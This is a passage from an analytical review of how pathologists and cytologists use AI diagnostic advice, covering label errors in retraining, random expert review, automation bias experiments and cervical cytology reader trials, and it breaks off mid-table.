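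The planted errors therefore did no visible damage. Marzahl and colleagues offer a reason to be careful with this result, which is that they had added exactly as many false dividing cells as they had removed true ones. A little algebra shows why that matters. Let p be the chance that a cell with a certain appearance is really dividing. A classifier trained on perfect labels calls such a cell dividing when p is above 0.5. Now suppose that a share d of the dividing cells lose their label at random, and a share a of the other cells wrongly gain one. The chance that a cell with this appearance carries the label is then

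(1 − d) × p + a × (1 − p)

If dividing and non-dividing cells are mislabeled at the same rate, and that rate is below one half, a cell is more likely than not to be labeled dividing exactly when it is more likely than not to be dividing. The errors make the labels noisier but don't move the classifier's decision boundary. If 20% of dividing cells are labeled non-dividing and no errors go the other way, the boundary moves. The classifier then labels a cell dividing only when the probability that it is dividing is above 0.625, so it misses borderline dividing cells.

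The experts' corrections barely changed the balance between fakes and deletions, since about 77 percent of the fakes and 72 percent of the deletions remained. Real errors are unlikely to be this balanced or this random. If a detector misses nearly all the faint abnormal cells and the reviewers do not add them back, d is close to 1 for faint cells, and the next classifier learns to treat faint cells as normal.

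Studies of other images partly support this worry. In *Detecting and refurbishing ground truth errors during training* (2026), which used heart ultrasound, random label errors did modest harm and systematic ones did more, except that the model tolerated incomplete labels even when they were systematic. *Pushing the limits of cell segmentation models for imaging mass cytometry* (2024) similarly found that a model for outlining cells still performed well until about half the cells were missing from its training labels. But both tasks involve drawing outlines, and a model can learn the shape of a cell from the labels that remain. A classifier that never sees a faint HSIL cell labelled as HSIL has no examples from which to learn that such cells are HSIL.

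There is good evidence that real label errors in cytology run in one direction. Gitau, Paulson and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stage Fine-Tuning of Pathology Foundation Models with Head-Diverse Ensembling*, trained a classifier on a public set of white blood cells. Blood specialists then reviewed all 1,789 cells where the classifier disagreed with the original label. They judged the label wrong in 54.5 percent of cases, the classifier wrong in 34.9 percent, and the rest ambiguous. When the classifier identified a blast in a cell labeled as a lymphocyte, which is a normal cell, the label was usually wrong. When it identified a lymphocyte in a cell labeled as a blast, the classifier was often wrong. In both cases, the typical error was to call a blast normal.

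The specialists also checked 1,954 cells on which the classifier and the label agreed, and found 8 percent of those labels wrong. The sample was spread across the classes, so 8 percent is not the error rate for the whole set. But it shows that the common shortcut of reviewing only the cells where the software disagrees with the label can miss errors, because a classifier trained on wrong labels can repeat them.

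*Evaluating AI in leukocyte classification* compared a commercial blood analyser with 15 specialists and found that the analyser placed ambiguous cells at earlier stages of development than the specialists did. Retraining the analyser on such specialists' corrections would shift its labels towards later stages, whether or not those were correct. *Pre-analytical reporting in AI-assisted cervical cytology* similarly warns that a model trained on one pathologist's labels can learn that pathologist's personal habits.

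Repeated retraining could make this worse. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) studied a classifier that retrains in rounds, each time adding some examples labelled by people and some labelled by its own previous version. Its accuracy and bias both rose as the data grew. In a laboratory, any machine label that a cytologist passes without really judging it is in effect still the classifier's own, although the records would list it as confirmed by an expert.

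### A nasal cytology tool that learns from its users

*A Human–AI interaction paradigm and its application to rhinocytology* (Desolda, Dimauro and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that uses the physician's corrections directly for retraining. Rhinocytology is the study of cells scraped from the lining of the nose. A physician normally examines 50 microscope fields and counts the cells of each type, which takes about 15 minutes per slide. The software, Rhino-Cyt, finds the cells and sorts them into nine types.

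In the redesigned version, the physician opens a gallery of cells of one type, grouped by the software's confidence. For each cell, the software gives a short written explanation based on features such as colour. If the physician confirms or changes the type, that cell joins the training data for the final classifier. If she marks an explanation as right or wrong, the cell joins the training data for the part of the software that recognises that feature. She may also be able to switch off a feature that the software has learned badly.

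Nine physicians tried both the original and the redesigned version, in varying order. The researchers had put wrongly classified cells into the galleries and asked the physicians to find and correct them. Questionnaires on workload, trust and willingness to use the tool showed no significant difference between the versions, which is unsurprising with nine people. The observations were more useful, showing that noticeably fewer physicians completed the correction in the redesigned version, where reclassifying a cell took two steps instead of one click. The physicians hardly ever edited the explanations.

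*Bias in the Loop* (2025) found a similar effect of effort outside medicine, in an experiment where people checked values that an AI had extracted from tables of emissions data. When they had to supply the right value for every error they reported, they corrected fewer errors but also made fewer needless changes. People who disliked AI corrected more and were more accurate overall.

One of Desolda's physicians also pointed out that an expert may be sure a cell is not an eosinophil without knowing what it is. If the tool makes the expert choose a type, the expert has to guess, and the guess becomes a training label. Desolda and colleagues propose a separate class for such cells. Retraining would then lower the probability of the rejected type without treating any other type as correct.

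The study did not test whether the corrections improved the classifier or what happens when a physician overrules a correct classification. Wrong overrides matter more in a tool that learns from corrections, because they would affect later patients as well as the present one.

### Random review

All these schemes have trouble finding the errors that nobody corrects. In *Conformal Annotation with Randomized Expert Review*, Zhang, Huang and Jin (2026) propose a way to measure such errors while an expert labels only a small share of the cells, which they developed for tissue slides. A classifier scores every cell for each possible type, and the cells arrive in batches of about 500 neighbours. The user picks a target error rate, here 10 percent, and the method works as follows.

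1. An expert labels one starting batch in full.
2. For each type, the method takes the reviewed cells that truly belong to it and sets a cutoff that about 10 percent of their scores fall below.
3. Each new cell gets a list of all the types whose score reaches the cutoff. A clear case might get only "ductal", and an unclear one "ductal or acinar".
4. The method draws 10 percent of the batch at random, and the expert labels these cells, however clear they seem.
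5. Any other cell with a single type on its list receives that label without review. If the list is empty, the cell receives the type with the highest score. A cell with two or more types waits for an expert, who can use the list as a set of candidates.
6. The method checks how often the lists of the randomly drawn cells left out the true type, and adjusts the cutoffs before the next batch.

The adjustment in the last step is simple. For each type, the method keeps a running level α, which starts at 0.10 and determines the cutoff. Every reviewed cell of that type changes the level by

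γ × (0.10 − miss)

where γ is a small step size and miss is 1 if the list left out the true type and 0 if it did not. A miss lowers the level by 0.9γ, which lowers the cutoff, makes the lists longer and sends more cells to the expert. A list that includes the true type raises the level by only 0.1γ. The two balance when one list in ten misses. An automatic label can be wrong only if the list left out the true type, so in the long run the share of wrong automatic labels cannot exceed the target either.

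The guarantee depends on drawing the cells at random after the lists are fixed. If the expert reviewed only unclear cells, she would never see the errors made with high confidence. A random sample includes cells classified with high confidence in their true proportion, so its error rate is a fair estimate of the rate among the cells nobody reviews. A laboratory can likewise review a random sample of the slides that the software has passed as negative.

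Zhang and colleagues tested the method on about 315,000 cells from the pancreas, lung and ovary. The rate of missed types moved towards 10 percent in most tests and was furthest from it for rare types. In lung tissue, up to 70 percent of the cells needed no expert. The method correctly gave almost no automatic labels to hormone-producing cells in the pancreas, because the classifier was unreliable on them. Setting the cutoffs once, from ten labelled batches, gave much more erratic error rates on the rest of the slide.

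The 10 percent limit applies to all unreviewed cells, not only those with automatic labels. If 300 out of 1,000 unreviewed cells received an automatic label, up to 100 of those labels, or a third, could be wrong without breaking the guarantee.

The method also assumes that the expert's answers are right. The main tests used reference labels based on each cell's gene activity instead of a person's answers. In the interface the researchers propose, the expert sees each sampled cell with the classifier's preferred type already marked and changes it if it is wrong. Marzahl's experts worked the same way and left most of the planted wrong labels uncorrected. An expert who noticed only half the errors would make a true error rate of 20 percent look like 10 percent, and the method would loosen its cutoffs. Hiding the classifier's label from the expert would avoid this bias. If Höfener's timings apply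 here, that would take about 1.8 seconds more per cell, or a minute and a half for the 50 sampled cells in a batch.

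## Experiments on anchoring and automation bias in pathologists

Experts in Marzahl's experiment could only keep or change each planted label, so it could not show whether the machine's answer had shifted their judgement partway toward it. A task with a numerical answer can show this, because researchers can measure how far the expert's estimate moves. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of such an experiment, which the same group also describes in two earlier papers.

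### Estimating tumour cells by eye

The task comes from tissue pathology, not cytology. The 28 participants, 25 of them pathologists, estimated what percentage of the cells in images of breast and bowel cancer tissue were tumour cells. Laboratories need this figure before a genetic test because the test can miss a mutation if the sample has too few tumour cells. The usual minimum for direct DNA sequencing is 25 percent. If a pathologist overestimates the percentage in such a sample, the test may give a false negative and the patient may get the wrong treatment.

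The task is still close enough to cytology to be informative. Readers don't have time to count every cell, so they sort the cells at a glance into tumour cells and others and estimate the proportion of tumour cells. Marzahl's experts did something similar when they graded iron in lung cells. The estimate is difficult because tumour cells are often larger than the surrounding inflammatory cells and fill more of the image than their number would suggest. But each image showed only a small area that the researchers had already chosen. Participants did not have to search for a few abnormal cells among thousands, so the experiment can show how advice affects the interpretation of cells in view but not how often people miss cells that the software fails to show.

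Participants first estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images without help. At least two weeks later, they saw the same images with a percentage from a cell detector. This was a real detector trained only on breast images, and it was very accurate on about half of the 20 images but made many errors on the rest. The screen also showed one example each of a tumour cell and a normal cell, and participants could switch on coloured dots showing how the detector had classified each cell. For half of the images in each round, a ten-second countdown ran and the image blurred after 7.5 seconds, but participants could still answer after the countdown ended.

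Advice made the estimates more accurate on average. Without the timer, the mean distance from the reference percentage fell from 13.6 to 11.7 points, and with the timer it fell from 15.3 to 12.2. As in Marzahl's experiment, part of this gain may come from practice.

### Crossing the 25 percent line

Rosbach and colleagues treated an estimate as correct if it was on the same side of 25 percent as the reference. They defined a negative consultation as a case where the unaided estimate was correct but the detector's figure and the aided estimate were both incorrect.

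The 28 participants made 560 aided estimates. In 67 of these, participants switched to the detector's side of the treatment threshold, correctly in 29 cases and wrongly in 38. The 38 wrong switches give the study's automation bias rate of roughly 7 percent. Although advice reduced the average error, the switches did slightly more harm than good, but the difference is small enough to be chance.

The 7 percent understates how often wrong advice turned a correct estimate into a wrong one. The 560 estimates include those where a negative consultation was impossible because the detector was right or the participant had already been wrong alone. If the detector was on the wrong side for five of the 20 images, at most 140 estimates were at risk, and wrong advice led to a wrong final estimate in at least 27 percent of them.

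### Weight of advice

The measure for partial shifts is the weight of advice:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a pathologist first estimates 30 percent, the detector's estimate is 15, and she settles on 22. Her weight of advice is (22 − 30) / (15 − 30), or 0.53, so she moved slightly more than halfway toward the detector's estimate. If the true figure is 35 percent, she has also crossed to the wrong side of the 25 percent cutoff, and this counts as a negative consultation in the study. If she had started at 45 and moved by the same fraction, she would have ended at 29, and there would have been no error to count. The anchoring is equally strong in both cases, but it changes what happens to the patient only in the first.

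The formula fails when the advice equals the first estimate, because it then divides by zero. It also gives a negative number when someone moves away from the advice. Rosbach and colleagues therefore averaged a version that always lies between 0 and 1:

|final − first| / (|final − advice| + |final − first|)

This version also gives 0.53 for the pathologist in the example. But if she had gone from 30 up to 38, away from the advice of 15, the original formula would give −0.53 and this version would give 0.26, as if she had followed the advice about a quarter of the way. The study's average of 0.51 is therefore probably too high, since any random change between the two rounds adds to it.

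The researchers also fitted a mixed model, a regression that lets each participant have a different starting level. Apart from a constant, it came to

Final estimate = 0.55 × first estimate + 0.44 × advice

With a first estimate of 30 and advice of 15, the final estimate would be about 23, so the pathologists seem to have weighted the detector's advice nearly as heavily as their own estimates. Rosbach and colleagues compare this with earlier research in which people moved about 30 percent of the way towards advice in general and 45 percent towards advice from an algorithm, while family doctors assessing cancer risk moved 54 percent.

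A weight near one half is not evidence of bias by itself. If two estimates have independent errors and neither is systematically too high or too low, the best weight for the advice is

(reader's error)² / ((reader's error)² + (machine's error)²)

where each error is a typical size, such as a standard deviation. When both are equally accurate, this gives 0.5. If the machine's errors are twice as large, the best weight is 0.2, and if they are half as large, it is 0.8. A pathologist who always averaged her estimate with that of an equally good detector would be doing the right thing on the whole and would still produce negative consultations whenever the detector was badly off.

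A pathologist could do better by noticing when the detector was wrong, and there is some evidence that the participants did. In the model, the detector's advice had a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than the participant's first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. But this difference overstates their judgement, because the first group contains the cases where the first estimate was unusually bad. A second look at such an image would tend to produce a better estimate, and so one closer to the good advice, even if the participant ignored that advice. The weight of 0.30 is more worrying, because it reflects a pull towards advice that was worse than the participant's own first estimate.

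### Time pressure, experience and confidence

There were 19 negative consultations both with and without the timer. The resulting estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with the timer and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe. But the 8.4-point difference could be chance, because its standard error is about 6 points. Each condition had only 19 cases, and the errors varied widely in both.

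The evidence that people relied more on the detector when hurried is stronger. The average of the 0-to-1 measure rose from 0.48 to 0.54, which was statistically significant, and the weight of the advice in the model rose from 0.41 to 0.48. Two things besides bias could explain this. People estimated less accurately with the timer even without advice, so giving more weight to the detector was reasonable. Hurried estimates are also likely to vary more from one round to the next, which raises the 0-to-1 measure on its own. A ten-second countdown also only roughly imitates the pressure in a laboratory, which comes from the number of cases waiting.

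More experienced participants relied less on the detector. The researchers divided experience into four bands, from under five years to over 15, and reliance fell by 0.06 with each band. If expected reliance were 0.61 in the lowest band, it would be 0.43 in the highest. Only two participants were in the lowest band. Lower reliance does not mean better use of advice, because a veteran who ignores the detector also ignores it when it is right.

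Studies of diagnosis disagree on whether experience protects against wrong advice. In *Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification*, 11 pathologists distinguished two kinds of liver cancer. At every level of experience, wrong advice cut their odds of a correct answer to about a quarter of what they would otherwise have been. A pathologist who would otherwise be right 80 percent of the time would be right only about 50 percent of the time.

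Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, had eight pathologists read 115 throat biopsies with and without AI, in random order and at least two weeks apart. With AI, the pathologists found 88.8 percent of the invasive cancers, up from 82.7 percent. But in five readings, a pathologist who had recognised a cancer alone missed it when the AI called it something milder. Less experienced pathologists accepted even the AI's worst errors, in which it called a cancer low-grade or normal. One specialist rejected a low-grade label but chose high-grade, which still missed the cancer. The AI had marked all of its errors on missed cancers as low-confidence, but the less experienced readers do not seem to have taken this into account. These five readings suggest that experience limits the size of the error more than its frequency,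 but they are far too few to settle the matter.

In Rosbach and colleagues' experiment, participants who were more confident in their unaided estimate later relied slightly less on the detector's advice (0.03 less per point on a five-point confidence scale, a result at the edge of statistical significance). But those who were more confident after seeing the advice had relied on it more, by 0.08 per point. Participants rated their confidence after submitting each estimate, so it is unclear whether they followed the detector because they felt sure or felt sure because their answer matched the detector's.

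### When the person and the machine make the same error

Agreement with a machine can also strengthen a mistake. Suppose a pathologist estimates 50 percent when the true figure is 30, and the detector gives 55. Because the two estimates are close, she has no prompt to look again, so she keeps her error and may feel more certain of it. Researchers call this false confirmation. Counts of negative consultations exclude such cases because the pathologist's first estimate was already wrong.

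Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in the same experiment in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*. They selected cases where both the first and the final estimate were more than five points from the truth, and divided them by whether the detector's figure was within 15 points of the first estimate. In the close group, they kept only cases where the detector was also wrong and all three figures were too high or all three were too low.

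| Detector's figure | Cases | Weight of first estimate | Weight of advice | Mean confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the first estimate, with a shared error | 78 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 3.87 |
| More than 15 points away | 139 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 3.24 |

The data are too weak to show that experts give more weight to advice that matches their own mistakes, which Rosbach and colleagues consider proven by the difference between weights of 0.60 and 0.43. These weights have standard errors of 0.17 and 0.06, so the gap of 0.17 is smaller than its own standard error of about 0.18. It is also very difficult to separate the influence of the first estimate from that of the advice in a regression when the two numbers are nearly the same. The selection favoured the expected result too, because a participant who corrected the shared error dropped out of the analysis.

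The researchers also base their case on the finding that the further the first estimate was from the advice, the further the final estimate was too, with a slope of 0.61. But a person who always moves the same fraction of the way towards the advice produces this pattern automatically. If her weight of advice is w, the remaining distance is 1 − w times the original distance, so a slope of 0.61 corresponds to a constant weight of 0.39. The researchers recognise this problem and offer the comparison in the table as an answer. The same arithmetic explains their surprising finding that time pressure weakened the bias. The slope fell from 0.65 to 0.56 with the timer, which is equivalent to the weight rising from 0.35 to 0.44. This is further evidence that hurried people relied more on the detector.

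The gap in confidence is more believable, since people generally feel surer of their own view when they hear it repeated. This added confidence is reasonable when the second view is independent, but misleading if the detector errs on the same images that the person finds hard, and in the same direction.

### What a second unaided reading would show

All these figures compare a first estimate with one made at least two weeks later, and people who estimate a percentage by eye rarely give the same number twice. The second estimate always came with advice, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the advice from ordinary variation. Some of the 38 negative consultations would have happened without the advice, because any estimate that crossed the 25 percent line on an image the detector got wrong counted as one.

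A simple calculation gives a rough estimate of how many. Suppose the true figure is above 25 percent, the detector's figure is 15 percent, and the difference between a participant's first and second unaided estimates has a standard deviation of ten points. With advice, the participant makes a new estimate and averages it equally with the detector's figure. The result depends on the ten-point standard deviation, which is an assumption.

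| First estimate | Second estimate below 25%, no advice | Second estimate below 25%, with advice | Share that would happen without advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 31% | 69% | 45% |
| 35 | 16% | 50% | 32% |
| 40 | 7% | 31% | 22% |
| 45 | 2% | 16% | 14% |

If participants gave the advice a weight of only 0.25, the shares would range from 48 to 71 percent. On these assumptions, ordinary variation would account for between one and five of the seven percentage points. The images the detector misjudged were probably also hard for people, which would raise that figure.

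The weight of 0.44 has the same weakness. A participant who ignored the advice and simply estimated again would still appear to give it some weight, because each of her estimates contains random error and the detector's figure, which also follows the true percentage, helps to predict the second one. If her estimates scatter by seven points around her settled view and the detector typically lies 15 points from that view, the regression would give the advice a weight of 7² / (7² + 15²), or about 0.18. The advice probably did move people, since 0.44 is well above 0.18, but by less than the coefficient suggests.

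The experiment needed a control group that did the second round without advice. A partial check is still possible because Rosbach and colleagues published the participants' answers. Anyone could count how often people who first agreed with the detector switched to the other side of the threshold in the second round. Advice cannot explain those switches, so they would give a minimum estimate of how much answers ordinarily vary between rounds.

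The sample is another limit of *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), because the participants were unpaid and came from the researchers' professional network. They also saw no clinical information and knew that no patient depended on the answer, so they may have taken less care than at work.

### Experts who rely too little

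In other experiments, experts turned down advice that would have helped them. Meyer, Khademi and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of artificial intelligence on pathologists' decisions*, asked 116 pathologists and students to grade 12 prostate biopsies online, some with AI advice and some without. Accuracy was 87 percent without advice and 92 percent with it. Meyer and colleagues conclude that pathologists are willing to rely on AI. But according to CAP TODAY's *Use of artificial intelligence in clinical diagnosis* (2022), the AI was a mock-up that always gave the correct grade, so participants turned down a correct answer in about 8 percent of the aided cases.

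Telling participants how accurate the algorithm was and how it worked made no significant difference. Because the advice was never wrong, the experiment could detect too little reliance but not too much. The researchers recruited from an open Facebook group and did not check credentials, so part of the 8 percent may not apply to working pathologists.

When verified specialists read the throat biopsies with AI, they changed its correct diagnosis of invasive cancer to high-grade dysplasia, a precancerous change, in 15 readings. The AI's confidence was high in 12 of these. Such overrides were about three times as common as the reverse error, in which the AI led a pathologist to drop a correct cancer diagnosis she had made without it, which happened in five readings.

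*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest experiment, which was in radiology. In it, 227 radiologists estimated the probability of various conditions on chest X-rays, with or without seeing an AI's probabilities. Accuracy was measured against the assessments of five chest specialists. The AI alone was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. Seeing its output brought their probabilities 18.3 percent closer to it but did not improve their accuracy on average. They did better when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and worse when its probability was in the middle of the range. The AI's output also helped radiologists who had been uncertain, and harmed those who had been correctly confident that nothing was there.

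To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues compare the radiologists with an ideal reader who updates her odds by the rules of probability. The ideal reader multiplies her own odds by the strength of the AI's evidence, meaning how much more often the AI gives such a figure when the condition is present than when it is absent. The model describes real people as

Final odds = (own odds)^d × (strength of the AI's evidence)^b

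For an ideal reader, b and d both equal 1. The radiologists' b was lower than their d, so they gave the AI too little weight, which Agarwal and colleagues call automation neglect. They also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own estimate, although both were based on the same X-ray and their estimate already included some of the AI's evidence.

Underweighting the AI and treating its output as independent evidence are mistakes that work in opposite directions, and an invented case shows how they can combine. A radiologist thinks a condition has a 30 percent chance of being present, which is odds of 0.43. The AI's figure is four times as likely when the condition is present as when it is absent, but much of that comes from a shadow she has already taken into account, and the new information should multiply her odds by only 1.5. The right answer is odds of 0.64, or 39 percent.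 If she treated the AI as fully independent, she would reach 63 percent. If she also underweighted it, with a b of 0.5, she would reach 46 percent, which is still too high. A person can thus rely too little on AI in general and still be misled by it in a particular case. Treating the AI as independent would also make false confirmation worse, because she would count its agreement as new evidence.

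Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the best arrangement in their setting would assign most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist without AI, and few to both together. The algorithm dates from 2019, but the errors they describe are in how people combine evidence, and giving too little weight to a more accurate AI would do more harm.

Their experiment also addresses two of the doubts about Rosbach's. Randomly assigned bonuses for accuracy made no significant difference, so payment may matter less than expected. Thirty-three of the radiologists assessed the same 60 patients in four sessions at least two weeks apart, sometimes with the AI and sometimes without. Their answers moved towards the AI's in the sessions that showed it, but not in later sessions without it, so advice does move experts beyond their ordinary variation. If everyone moved by the same fraction, the 18.3 percent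 would correspond to a weight of about 0.18, less than half of Rosbach's 0.44. Rosbach's lack of a control may explain some of that difference, but the tasks also differed, since the radiologists estimated probabilities from X-rays and Rosbach's participants estimated percentages of cells.

### Advice before or after a first judgement

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested whether it matters when radiologists see the AI's output. Nineteen veterinary radiologists checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings each. Eleven saw the AI's output from the start (concurrent reading). The other eight recorded their own answers first, then saw the AI's and could revise (AI as second reader).

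Participants who saw the AI's output from the start agreed with it on 91 percent of findings, compared with 89 percent for the others. Most findings were absent in most dogs, so high agreement was easy to reach and the gap looks smaller than it is. When the AI flagged a finding, the first group reported it 71 percent of the time and the second group 65 percent.

The clearest evidence of anchoring comes from findings near the AI's threshold for showing a flag, which was 60 percent confidence. Radiologists who saw the AI from the start reported 48 percent of findings at 60 to 65 percent confidence and 20 percent of those at 55 to 59 percent, a gap of 28 points. Those who answered first reported 40 and 25 percent, a gap of 15 points. They hardly ever changed an answer after seeing a flag, so their gap must come mostly from the images. The flag itself probably accounts for the other 13 points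 of the first group's gap.

The effect appeared mainly in less serious findings. When the AI flagged one of these, 76 percent of the first group's answers and 65 percent of the second group's agreed with it. For findings that needed immediate care, the figures were 67 and 65 percent, perhaps because radiologists examine such findings carefully whatever the software shows. If the same pattern holds in cytology, a flag would sway a reader more on ASC-US than on HSIL, but the study did not test cytology.

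The eight radiologists who recorded an answer before seeing the AI's changed only 70 of 10,560 answers afterwards, or about 5 percent of those where they disagreed with it, even though the AI was more accurate than they were. Recording an answer first had in effect anchored them on their own judgement. Participants in Rosbach's experiment moved much further towards the advice, perhaps partly because their first estimate was two weeks old and no longer on the screen.

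There was a trade-off on findings about which radiologists usually agree. When the AI was right, the group that saw it from the start was 96 percent accurate and the group that answered first was 94 percent accurate. When it was wrong, the figures were 62 and 66 percent. These gaps are small for 19 people, and overall accuracy was almost the same, at 91 and 90 percent. Answering first did not take longer, although reading times varied so much that the study could easily have missed a difference.

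On these figures, answering first raises accuracy by four points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by two when the AI is right. It would therefore raise overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong on more than a third of such findings, far more often than a useful system should be. A laboratory might still prefer it if a missed lesion does much more harm than a false alarm.

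## Reader trials in cervical cytology

Rosbach's pathologists and Fogliato's radiologists judged images without having to search through thousands of cells. Several groups, most of them in China, have tested cytologists diagnosing full cervical screening slides with or without AI. AI helped inexperienced readers in every study that tested them. But in two of the studies, readers with AI found fewer abnormal slides than the software did alone, and in a third study they found more.

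### Four readers and 1,920 slides

Xue and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised crossover trial on liquid-based Pap tests from 1,920 women. Four cytologists with one to three years' experience read the slides both under a microscope without software and on a screen with AI, four weeks apart, with the two methods in random order. According to *Deep Learning Assistance Versus Manual Reading in Cervical Cytopathology* (2026), on the medical news site ReachMD, the samples came from four Chinese centres, and two senior cytologists supplied the reference diagnosis, with a third to settle disagreements.

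| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Median time per slide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers with microscope | 71.3% | 85.1% | 175 seconds |
| Readers with AI | 85.7% | 86.5% | 31 seconds |
| Software alone | 91.8% | 84.0% | |

The gain in sensitivity has a 95 percent confidence interval of 7.6 to 21.1 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The difference in specificity (−1.0 to 3.8 points) could easily be due to chance. The researchers had set out to show only that AI did not lower specificity by more than five points, and the results showed this.

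The width of the intervals suggests that there were about 280 abnormal and 1,640 normal slides, each read once in each condition. If so, the readers found about 200 of the abnormal slides with the microscope and 240 with AI, while the software flagged 257.

### What the readers dropped

If the software's figures come from the same slides and the same cutoff, the readers must have turned some of its hits into misses. The smallest share they can have dropped is

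(91.8 − 85.7) / 91.8 = 6.6 percent

or about 17 slides. That assumes they rescued none of the 23 that the software missed. Every rescue has to be paid for with another dropped hit to arrive at the same total, so if they rescued all 23, they dropped 40, or 15.6 percent.

The software was probably scored on the same slides as the readers, but the published figures don't prove it. ReachMD presents the software's accuracy as a separate result and does not state which slides or cutoff it refers to. The software's area under the curve, 0.879, is exactly the average of its sensitivity and specificity, and the same is true of the readers with the microscope (0.782) and with AI (0.861). This happens when the area is calculated from one yes or no per slide instead of a range of scores. The analysis therefore seems to have treated the software as one more reader with a fixed cutoff, most naturally on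 the same slides. The readers may still never have seen the software's yes or no and worked only from the cells it marked. In that case, when they missed an abnormal slide that the software had caught, they had looked at the marked cells and judged them harmless.

How much this matters depends on which slides the readers dropped. *Deep Learning Assistance vs Manual Reading in Cervical Cytopathology* (2026), a later ReachMD article, reports that the software alone caught every slide of HSIL or worse, so its misses were all milder findings. Its sensitivity for the various kinds of abnormal cell ranged from 86.1 to 100 percent. Neither article reports whether the readers kept all the HSIL slides. If the 17 or more lost slides were ASC-US, an HPV test at the next visit might well make up for the loss, but losing even one HSIL slide would be more serious.

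The software alone wrongly flagged about 262 normal slides, and the junior readers using it wrongly flagged about 221, a net reduction of about one in six. This is a small improvement, given that false alarms are the easiest errors to correct. Either the readers accepted most of the software's false alarms, or they cleared many and added others of their own. If they cleared half, for example, they must also have flagged some 90 normal slides that the software had passed.

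The juniors' corrections removed 41 false alarms but also lost 17 hits. The laboratory could also have reduced false alarms at the expense of hits by raising the software's cutoff, and signal detection theory allows a rough comparison. Under the same assumptions as in the invented laboratory, d′ was 1.6 for the readers with the microscope, 2.2 with AI and 2.4 for the software. Raising the cutoff until the software's sensitivity fell to 85.7 percent would have raised its specificity to about 91 percent, compared with the readers' 86.5. By this estimate, the juniors' corrections were worse than a change of cutoff. The doubts about the slides and the cutoff also apply to this calculation, which covers only slides with enough readable cells because the trial left out the rest.

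### Junior and senior readers

In an earlier study, *Improving the Accuracy and Efficiency of Abnormal Cervical Squamous Cell Detection*, Xue, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained a system on 8,000 slides and tested it on the slides of 3,514 other women from several centres. The software gave each slide a risk score and set aside those with the lowest scores as negative. Junior or senior cytologists read the rest with its help, which allows a comparison between levels of experience.

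| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Juniors alone | 53.1% | 66.2% |
| Juniors with AI | 81.6% | 78.9% |
| Seniors alone | no significant difference from seniors with AI | 89.9% |
| Seniors with AI | no significant difference from seniors alone | 91.5% |
| Software alone | 89.4% | 66.4% |

The juniors in the 2023 study did very poorly without AI, flagging about half of the abnormal slides and a third of the normal ones. With AI, they closed 79 percent of the gap between their sensitivity and the software's, compared with 70 percent for the juniors in the 2026 trial. The same calculation as before implies that the juniors in the 2023 study missed at least 8.7 percent of the abnormal slides that the software had caught, again assuming the figures come from the same slides and cutoff.

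The juniors also did no better than the software would have done with a stricter cutoff. The normal-distribution model gives the software a specificity of about 78 percent at a sensitivity of 81.6 percent, almost the same as the juniors' 78.9 percent. Readers who can barely tell abnormal slides from normal ones are poorly equipped to correct the software, so AI can greatly raise their accuracy while their corrections add almost nothing.

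Part of the rise in specificity may not even involve reading. The software set aside 1,319 slides, or 37.5 percent of the total, and none of them was an abnormal squamous case. A slide that nobody reads cannot become a reader's false alarm. If the comparison counted these slides as correct negatives, as the design suggests, and the juniors judged the remaining normal slides exactly as badly as before, their specificity would have been

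37.5 + 0.625 × 66.2 = 78.9 percent

which is the reported figure. The exact match is a coincidence. The slides that the software is surest about are probably easier for people too, so removing them should help less than this, and the juniors must then have improved somewhat on the others. For seniors, the same sum predicts 93.7 percent, and the real figure was only 91.5. That fits the idea that seniors were already calling most of the discarded slides normal.

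The lack of misses among the 1,319 slides also warrants some caution. Xue and colleagues appear to have chosen the cutoff for setting slides aside, a risk score of 0.35, from the results on these same women, so it was bound to perform well on them. Even without that advantage, zero misses among 1,319 slides would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to about one in 440. The count also leaves out abnormal gland cells.

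The division of labour is still sensible, because the cytologists spent their time on the range of scores where the software missed abnormal slides. At the cutoff that gave 89.4 percent sensitivity, the software missed about one abnormal slide in ten, but at 0.35 it missed no squamous ones. The squamous slides it missed at the first cutoff must therefore have scored between the two, and the cytologists read every slide in that range.

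Senior readers gained so little because they had little room to improve. Their specificity was more than 20 percentage points above the software's, so accepting its false alarms would have made them worse. They evidently rejected nearly all of them, and their sensitivity barely changed (P = 0.45). That result rules out serious harm on average, but the software may have helped them catch a few abnormal cases and led them to miss a similar number by accepting its false negatives.

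In *Integration of AI‐Assisted in Digital Cervical Cytology Training*, trainees' mean test score rose from 68 without AI to 82 with it, and their mean time to finish fell from 32 minutes to 11. Average agreement between pairs of trainees (kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) also rose, from 0.54 to 0.73. Marzahl's experts also came to agree more, partly on the planted errors, so closer agreement among trainees is a good sign only to the extent that the software was right.

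### Concurrent, second and triage reading

*Deep Learning-Assisted System Improves Practical Effects in Cervical Cytopathology Diagnosis* (Xue, 2025) compared unaided reading with both of the reading orders that Fogliato tested and with triage, in which the software selects which slides a person reads. In a randomised four-way crossover, 108 certified cytologists with varying experience read 1,620 slides that laboratories had collected in 2021 and 2022.

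| Mode | Sensitivity | Specificity | Median time per slide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 66.2% | 72.5% | 200 seconds |
| Second (AI after an unaided reading) | 86.4% | 85.7% | 235 seconds |
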